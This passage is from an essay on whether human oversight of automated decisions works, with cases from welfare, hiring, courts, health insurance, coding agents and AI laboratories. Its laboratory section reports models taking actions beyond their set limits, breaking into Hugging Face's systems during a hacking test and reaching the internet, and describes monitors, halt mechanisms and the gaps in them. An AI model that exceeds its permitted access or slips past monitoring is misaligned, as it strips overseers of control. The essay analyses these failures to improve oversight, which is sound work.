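Both articles mainly cover what an organisation must provide. Neither sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. A deployer could train a benefits clerk, give the clerk full power to overrule the system, and then assign 400 cases a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A regulator might well decide that such oversight was not effective, but would have to argue this case by case.

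Article 14 is more exact about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, and an inspector could check the records for those confirmations. National or EU law may exempt police and border agencies on the grounds that the rule would be disproportionate.

### New York's hiring law

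New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, provides some evidence of how employers respond to a law on hiring algorithms. It requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Employers that do not comply face civil penalties.

Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for these documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates. The researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether the city's rules apply to them. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

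An employer can therefore escape the audit by saying that a recruiter makes the real decision, without having to show that the recruiter ever disagrees with the tool. This is an example of Green's complaint that a nominal human overseer can make a system look acceptable. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision, but closes part of the gap by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

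Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported a ratio of selection rates above 0.8. In US employment cases, a ratio below that threshold is commonly a reason to suspect discrimination. The tools may select people from different groups at similar rates, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover them. The law also lets auditors decide how to examine an algorithm and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

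The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the responsible city department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) also reports these figures. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. It has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports.

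The order led to little checking that anyone outside the companies could see. Some employers may have examined their tools privately, but neither the students nor the auditors could find out whether they had.

### Kentucky judges and a risk score

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It also recommended releasing people with low or moderate scores without money bail (a payment the defendant forfeits by not returning to court), but judges could still require bail money.

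In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson (2018) analysed more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Total releases before trial rose only slightly, partly because some of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased.

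Stevenson attributes the decline to judges returning to their previous habits. Judges may also have had reasons to change, since one who released more people and then saw more of them miss court could sensibly have become stricter. Without knowing whether judges set aside the score in the right cases, nobody can say whether the decline was a failure of compliance or a correction.

The order clearly had an effect at first. The economist Albright compared decisions in which judges had the same risk predictions but different recommendations, and found that the recommendations changed what the judges did. She suggests that following an official recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime. That protection probably weakens when judges see colleagues ignoring the recommendation without consequence. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff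 needed a supervisor's signature every time they wanted to go against a high score.

### When managers want the machine's answer

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a check that staff had carried out. Welfare benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, and a department compared the earnings they reported with annual income from tax records. When the figures differed, staff had usually sought payslips or contacted employers before claiming money back. From 2015 the department moved this work to recipients. If they did not respond or could not produce old payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from that.

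In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so the system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Anyone with irregular work was exposed to this error.

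The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation. Some frontline staff saw that the debts were wrong, and one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department in early 2017. The scheme continued until late 2019. By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 443,000 people. Tribunal members had overturned individual debts, but the department did not appeal, so it avoided a public ruling on the method.

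Staff in this case had good checking habits and could see the error, but the order did not give them the authority to stop the system that produced it. More training in automation bias would not have helped them.

UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, allegedly put a less visible kind of pressure on staff. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of nursing or rehabilitation a patient would need after leaving hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, a case manager could have offset a longer stay with a shorter one, but would still have had a reason not to depart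 from the program often.

The company says the tool does not decide coverage. A spokesperson told Becker's, which repeated the statement in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool serves as a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage depends on government criteria and the terms of the plan. Both this statement and STAT's report could be true. A person may make every decision while managers assess that person by how closely the decisions match a prediction. Overruling the program then counts against the employee even when the patient needed care for longer than predicted.

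The families of two patients who had died filed the lawsuit in 2023, and it has not settled the facts. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Becker's also reported that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents in six of seven disputed categories. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name experts in support of a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

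The most useful evidence would be the insurer's records of how often case managers departed from the projection before and after the reported goal, and of what happened to those who did so most often.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Case managers and judges handle one decision at a time, but people who use AI agents, which carry out tasks through many small actions, may face hundreds of permission requests a day. Claude Code, an agent from the AI developer Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

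*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

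Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", a classifier that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers, who had to approve every action, caught only six that the classifier missed, so 110 would have passed both checks.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer whose company's database is at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that users on its team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But the decline over a session fits older research on vigilance, and users' settings also suggest that people reduce their oversight, as about 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

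The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many of those rejections probably concern taste or design more than safety. Still, people seem to exercise more judgement when they review the whole task once than when they review its parts one by one.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a better habit, but the study did not establish whether the interruptions caught serious mistakes. Experienced users may also interrupt more because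 their agents do more without approval, and the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of new users.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. This replaced a procedural control, which depended on a tired person reading a prompt, with an engineered one. Employers can switch auto mode off for their whole organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sound if such changes are rare enough for someone to review them properly.

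### Amazon's disputed sign-off

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, the Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper also reported that an internal document had listed such changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the engineering meeting.

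Amazon denied introducing a new approval requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The public record does not show which account of the sign-off is right, so the sign-off cannot count as an example of a control that worked.

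Even if Amazon did issue the order, it might not have prevented the incident the company describes. The engineer acted on bad advice, and a senior colleague reviewing the resulting change might not have known that AI was involved without asking where the information came from.

Amazon had also been pressing its engineers to use the tools. *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'*, a Financial Times report, cites employees who said the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and most of those cut in the first round were middle managers, according to Roytburg. If experienced reviewers were among those who left, a sign-off rule would have given more work to fewer people. By October 2026 the company was telling engineers that using more AI did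 not necessarily mean doing better work, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

An earlier order is less disputed. In December 2025 a cost-calculation service in Amazon's cloud business failed for 13 hours after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes. Amazon blamed a misconfigured access role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool, and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. The rule applies whether or not AI wrote the change, so it doesn't depend on engineers disclosing that they used AI.

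### Utah's shrinking reviews

Utah has gone further than most governments in specifying in advance how human review of an AI system will decrease. A state programme lets companies test AI under a temporary exemption from licensing rules, and three of them use AI to prescribe medicines. Doctronic renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, excluding controlled substances. Legion also renews prescriptions, while Nolla Health writes new ones for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Physicians review fewer cases as each pilot proceeds.

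| Company | Review before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 | Random samples |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random samples |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th | Weekly samples |

The first two Doctronic stages come from *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford), though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second as a check of 10% of cases. The Nolla stages come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). For Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce also requires physician agreement with the AI to exceed 98% at the first stage and 99% at the second. That allows at most four disagreements in the first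 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000.

Samples of this size are better at revealing common errors than rare ones. If physicians found no dangerous prescription in 1,250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. With Nolla's 500 patients, it could be as high as about one in 170, although a mistake with an acne cream is likely to do less harm.

Doctronic's early results suggest that its physicians were reading the cases. In the first five months they agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and asked for more information in the rest. They also thought that 31% of its refusals were overly cautious. A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, which raised the agreement rate to 97%. Nobody reported a second review of the cases the first physician had approved, and rechecking the disagreements alone could only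 raise the rate. Fierce Healthcare notes that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data and that the state has begun an independent review.

The state's caution also appears to have had some effect. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report its agreement rates every month and lets either side end the arrangement at any time.

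The same agreement protects Doctronic's clinicians from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised. This avoids blaming doctors for decisions they did not make. But once only a sample of renewals is reviewed, no individual's licence is at stake in most prescriptions, so the sampling has to find the errors that a doctor worried about their licence might have caught.

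Utah did not consult its own medical licensing board about the Doctronic pilot, and the board learned of it after it had gone live. In April, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026) and kept the pilot running. It has since set up a joint working group with the board.

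Relaxing review once physicians agree with the AI often enough also favors careless reviewing. A physician who approves whatever the AI proposes will agree with it 100% of the time, and so would move a pilot to the next stage faster than a careful reviewer would. Doctronic's 91% agreement is therefore more reassuring than a perfect score would have been. Utah could also test the reviewers, as airports test baggage screeners, by adding a few invented patients for whom a renewal would be dangerous.

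## AI laboratories: who can halt a model, and what happened in 2026

AI developers train and test a model before any customer can use it, and several of the failures they disclosed in 2026 happened at that stage. A developer's main written commitment about such risks is its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that all the policies it examined set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Someone still has to recognise when those conditions are met and halt the model, and the frameworks are clearer about what executives should do than about what an engineer on call may do.

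### Who decides under the frameworks

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a model for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, then recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development.

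OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, adds little about halting a model. It covers severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Seven officers or groups, from the Safety Advisory Group to the general counsel, may propose changes to the document. Employees can report incidents, and response teams investigate and contain them. But OpenAI did not specify who may halt a training run, or whether an engineer on call may do so without asking permission. The framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases.

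Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint most of the directors. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, also lists this escalation for high-risk cases. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short.

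Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in the same comparison, requires committees "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council to approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The quoted wording does not specify which committee makes the final decision.

All of these chains end with senior people and suit decisions that can wait for a report. An executive deciding whether to release a model next month can read test results and ask for more. But if a model starts doing something dangerous overnight, someone has to act within minutes, and that person will probably be an engineer.

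In practice, an engineer on call at a laboratory can probably shut down a job, as engineers at most software companies can, but that is not the same as having stop authority. An engineer who halts an expensive training run over an ambiguous alert needs the assurance, which sailors on a carrier deck have, that nobody will punish a wrong call. A framework could provide that assurance in a sentence.

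The frameworks' focus on release has also become a weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee advanced models, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### What failed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that it had paused staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it had also taken actions outside the limits set for it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's existing tests had not covered this behaviour. Staff noticed it because only a limited group was using the model and the company was monitoring them. In the chain described earlier, testing failed, but staff still detected the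 problem and the company cut off access.

Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if they decide the alarm was false. This gives the decision to the person who most wants the work finished. Enbridge's control room had a similar weakness until its legal settlement required a second person to agree before an alarm could be dismissed early. OpenAI could ask its users to get a second person's agreement before dismissing the most serious alerts.

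OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company designed the safeguards after studying these failures. OpenAI has continued to adjust the monitor to interrupt users less often. That is sensible if most interruptions are unnecessary, but each adjustment could make the monitor miss more unwanted actions.

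Also in July, an OpenAI model accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes it as an unreleased model that got into external systems during an internal test of its hacking ability.

OpenAI described its response in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its most capable models from generating output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and began to require stronger barriers between the jobs and the internet.

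OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every job in which a model used tools. It had concentrated on the jobs it considered riskiest, which were staff use of its most capable models and its largest runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It did not say whether the July test was one of the unmonitored jobs.

The Hugging Face failure therefore began with the barriers the company had provided around the test, which were too weak. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an engineer saw a warning and ignored it, but it is less clear whether anyone was in a position to notice.

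The computing power that monitoring requires probably helps explain the gaps in it. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the output being monitored. Researchers who want that power for experiments have a reason to exempt jobs that look harmless. Only senior managers can settle this conflict for every team at once, and OpenAI's managers did so after the incident by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, once a model reaches a set level of capability.

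On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cyber risks.

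The August pause is good evidence that executives can halt training when they choose to, even when it sets back their schedule. OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers had asked for the pause or who ordered it.

The expanded monitoring did not prevent another failure in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring was designed to stop the run but reportedly only alerted staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

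If that report is right, the weak point was different from July's, because detection worked but an alert did not lead to a halt. The August rules had the same weakness, since they relied on staff to pause a job after an alert. A company can use a fifth more computing power to detect problems and still gain little if alerts do not lead to a halt.

Anthropic reportedly had a different kind of failure, in which a configuration error switched off one of its own safeguards. People don't have to remember to apply an engineered control, so they may not notice when it stops working, as happened with FirstEnergy's alarms. A laboratory can guard against this by regularly triggering each safeguard to check that it responds.

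These diagnoses depend heavily on the developers' own accounts. A company that investigates itself may identify a gap in monitoring but not the deadline that discouraged staff from closing it.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had failures that involved no unexpected behaviour by a model. Its chatbot, Grok, follows standing instructions that staff can edit quickly. In February users found an instruction to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

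In May, Grok began bringing up claims of violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

xAI's review was a procedural control, since it worked only if employees chose to submit their changes to it. After the May incident the company promised to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish the instructions, and to keep a monitoring team on duty at all hours. If xAI carried out the promise to block unreviewed changes, it replaced a rule that employees could skip with one that the software enforces.

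The company could have done this in February. Babuschkin's explanation fits the pattern Hopkins warns about, in which managers attribute a failure to a worker's culture and leave the structure as it was. If one person can alter what a chatbot tells millions of people, a newcomer's attitude matters less than the lack of a barrier to such changes. Software teams commonly require a second person to approve a change before it goes live, and xAI could have built a similar barrier just as easily.

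### Safety cases and vetoes

OpenAI's longer-term response to its own incidents was to ask for a safety case before training goes ahead. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries, where a company typically has to justify a system before operating it. This reverses the burden of proof that engineers faced before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that flying would be unsafe.

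On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most capable models. It described full safety cases as something to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

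*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. They require a document explaining how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company confines the model, and how it monitors the run. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond.

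The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately begin pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, investigators are supposed to look for the cause by experiment, for example by repeating parts of the training without a suspected ingredient, and then publish their findings.

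凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), on another Chinese news site, adds that the leaders in charge of a run answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews should reflect this. Hopkins favours this kind of incentive. Its effect will depend on how much weight the reviews give safety relative to research results. At Texas City, managers' bonuses depended far more on costs than on safety.

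Individual vetoes are better than a committee that decides by consensus, since a head of safety who objects does not have to persuade anyone else. But they protect best when their holders would object for different reasons. If a launch date puts equal pressure on all of them, three vetoes may protect little more than one. The dissenting report could help because it puts a specific objection in writing before the senior leaders meet. However, its author is a colleague and may need some courage to write a harsh one.

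These vetoes also belong only to executives. The guidelines let a training engineer argue through the dissenting report but, as these accounts describe them, do not let the engineer refuse. That arrangement makes sense before a run starts, when senior people have time to weigh the evidence, but it does not help once the run is under way.

Westover (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* and doubts that safety cases can work at all. He criticises a version of the approach in which outside auditors can halt a company's development if they find its argument unconvincing. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on judgement, and companies under pressure to continue would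 get approval to carry on much as before.

Westover also objects that such schemes act too late, since a company that checks for danger only just before releasing a model is like a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff. OpenAI's guidelines partly answer this because they also apply before training continues. They do not address his concern that someone could steal a company's research methods and use them to build dangerous models elsewhere.

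The objection about judgement is harder to answer. Meyer and Rowan's decoupling is a real danger for a document that few outsiders can check. But a safety case can be useful without proving a model safe. A team that has to write down how it confines a model may discover that some jobs lack monitoring, which is roughly the gap OpenAI found after July. Claims about confinement are also easier to verify than a claim that the model has no bad intentions. According to 卜, the guidelines call for giving auditors enough access to test the argument. That access will matter most for specific claims about equipment, which an auditor can show to be false.

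### Who presses the button

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model generates output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail and to stop the models if it goes down itself, whereas FirstEnergy's alarm software failed silently.

Control Room greatly improves the last step, but the 35 seconds covers only the time after someone has decided to act. The August rules show how long the earlier steps can take. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

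If both half-hour steps took their full time, a model could continue for an hour before the 35-second halt began, and the halt would account for about 1% of the total delay. OpenAI may have shortened the earlier steps since August, and the most serious alerts may well arrive faster than the target. Even so, speeding up the decision would now reduce the delay much more than speeding up the halt.

Like Enbridge's ten-minute rule, the half-hour rule usefully makes a halt the default when nobody is sure. But under both rules, staff can accept a familiar, harmless explanation and carry on. A research team whose run is at stake may be quick to find one, particularly if most alerts turn out to be false. The word "conclusively" is meant to prevent this, but staff under pressure will decide what counts as conclusive.

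OpenAI has since automated part of the decision. Under the September guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the November safeguards. The company also reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

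Between July and November, OpenAI described several ways to halt a model. It was still putting some of the September guidelines into practice when it published them.

| Situation | Who or what halts the model | Does a person have to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | Any of the senior leaders who review the safety case | Yes |
| Model in training reaches the internet | Automatic stop | No |
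| Nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time | Automatic pause | No |
| Staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Safety, security and research teams | Yes |
| Monitor objects to a staff member's session | Monitor pauses it; the user may resume | Only to resume |
| Control Room fails | Automatic stop | No |
| Before release | Chief executive or a delegate, overseen by the board | Yes |

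The automatic pause helps when a person is asleep or has missed the page, but not when someone acknowledges the alert and then hesitates. In that case the three teams still decide, and OpenAI's August post did not explain what happens if they disagree.

The number of teams that must agree to a halt could matter more than the speed of the switch. Suppose each team independently judges a halt necessary in 60% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. The chance of a halt in either case then depends heavily on how many teams must agree.

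| Rule | Real emergencies halted | False alarms halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team can halt | 94% | 27% |
| Two teams must agree | 65% | 3% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 0.1% |

The teams look at the same evidence and talk to one another, so they would not be fully independent, and the real differences between the rules would be smaller. But choosing a rule still means choosing which mistake to prefer. Letting any one team halt a job would cause many unnecessary halts, while requiring unanimity would let most emergencies continue.

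OpenAI's wording fits the first rule best, because if one team has serious doubts, the teams have not conclusively ruled out a problem. The consequences of a mistake also favour it. A false halt wastes computing time, but staff can normally resume a paused job, whereas they may not be able to undo what a model has done on someone else's systems. The company could remove the ambiguity by stating that any one team may halt a job and that all three must agree before it resumes.

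Software halts a model automatically in a few defined situations, and executives decide beforehand whether a run or a release goes ahead. In the remaining ambiguous cases, whoever is on call decides, within a time limit that executives set. The researchers on call understand the run best and have the strongest interest in continuing it.

### Could a laboratory run like a nuclear plant?

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed their culture and did not think another rule would solve the problem. He said OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and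 he criticised the optimistic assumption that problems will be sorted out. He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The record from August and September supports that statement but does not refute the criticism, because a company can add safeguards after every incident and still be working too fast to find the next gap before a model does.

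Robinson was well placed to see how launch dates affected safety work, though he was only one person and had decided to leave. The incidents only partly support his diagnosis. OpenAI says the July failure came from missing barriers and incomplete monitoring, and that staff did not knowingly break a rule. A company's choice of which jobs to leave unmonitored may also reflect its culture, but a claim about culture that fits every possible failure explains little.

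Hopkins would probably accept much of Robinson's complaint but reject his explanation. If researchers hurry because leaders reward launches, the remedy is to change what leaders reward and who can say no. OpenAI tried to do this in its September guidelines through vetoes and performance reviews. In October, it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, which they dispute. The dismissals may have made staff less confident that they can raise concerns safely.

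There is a serious argument that an AI laboratory cannot work like a nuclear plant. Plant operators run a well-understood design steadily for decades, whereas AI researchers train models to find out what the models can do. OpenAI argued in its July post that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited, monitored use reveals problems that tests miss. A nuclear plant that discovered its hazards this way would not get a licence. Leveson and colleagues made a similar objection about aircraft carriers, whose reliable habits developed around technology that changes slowly.

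This argument applies more strongly to the model than to the safeguards around it. Researchers may not be able to predict a new model's behaviour, but they can specify which networks it may reach, who answers an alert and how often to test the stop mechanism. As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI's failures in July and September were largely in these safeguards. Rules can be rigorous and still change, as Diablo Canyon's much-revised procedures show.

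Confining a model is still harder than confining radiation, because a capable model pursuing a goal may find and use gaps that its developers missed. Barriers that held against one model may fail against the next, even if staff maintain them perfectly. OpenAI therefore uses its own models to attack its barriers continuously, which no reactor operator has to do. Laboratories have good reason to leave more margin than a nuclear plant would, and to slow down when the margin becomes uncertain.

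Nuclear plants also have a regulator that can close them, as it closed Peach Bottom, and a laboratory cannot create such a regulator for itself. AISI wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers and wanted to help the industry agree on good practice. If a developer adopts nuclear-style procedures but no outside body can shut it down, its own executives can still relax those procedures.

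## How warnings reach the people who can act on them

Executives can read a safety rule, but they have more trouble finding out whether engineers followed it. If someone skips a check but marks it as done, the record looks the same as if they had done it, as happened at Texas City and Walkerton. Usually only someone who was present knows whether the check was done, so senior managers depend on that person to tell them.

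That person has reasons to keep quiet. Speaking up, like stopping a job, may annoy a supervisor over a danger that never materialises. Warnings also get lost on the way up. Suppose a concern has to go through four fairly conscientious managers, each of whom passes on 80% of what they hear. Only about 41% of concerns will reach the top (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Admiral Rickover avoided this loss by having his captains write to him directly.

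### Wards that reported more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined a study of drug errors in hospitals. She surveyed staff in eight units about their leaders and teamwork, while medical investigators separately measured error rates. Detected error rates were higher in units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly, the opposite of what she had expected (Edmondson 1996, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*). The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

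Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to interview and observe the staff, without telling him what she had found. Nurses in the two units with the most reported errors described mistakes as normal things to document, while nurses in the punitive units feared blame. One said she had been made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" (*Secret Errors Kill*, Harvard Magazine, 2001). Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, willingness to report may matter more.

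Error reports can mislead a manager about which ward is safer. Suppose staff in Ward A make 100 errors a month and report 5% of them, while staff in Ward B make 60 and report 60%. The records will show five errors in Ward A and 36 in Ward B, so a hospital that ranks wards by their records will praise the more dangerous one. If the hospital tells Ward B to halve its reported errors, the easiest way for staff to comply is to report half as many.

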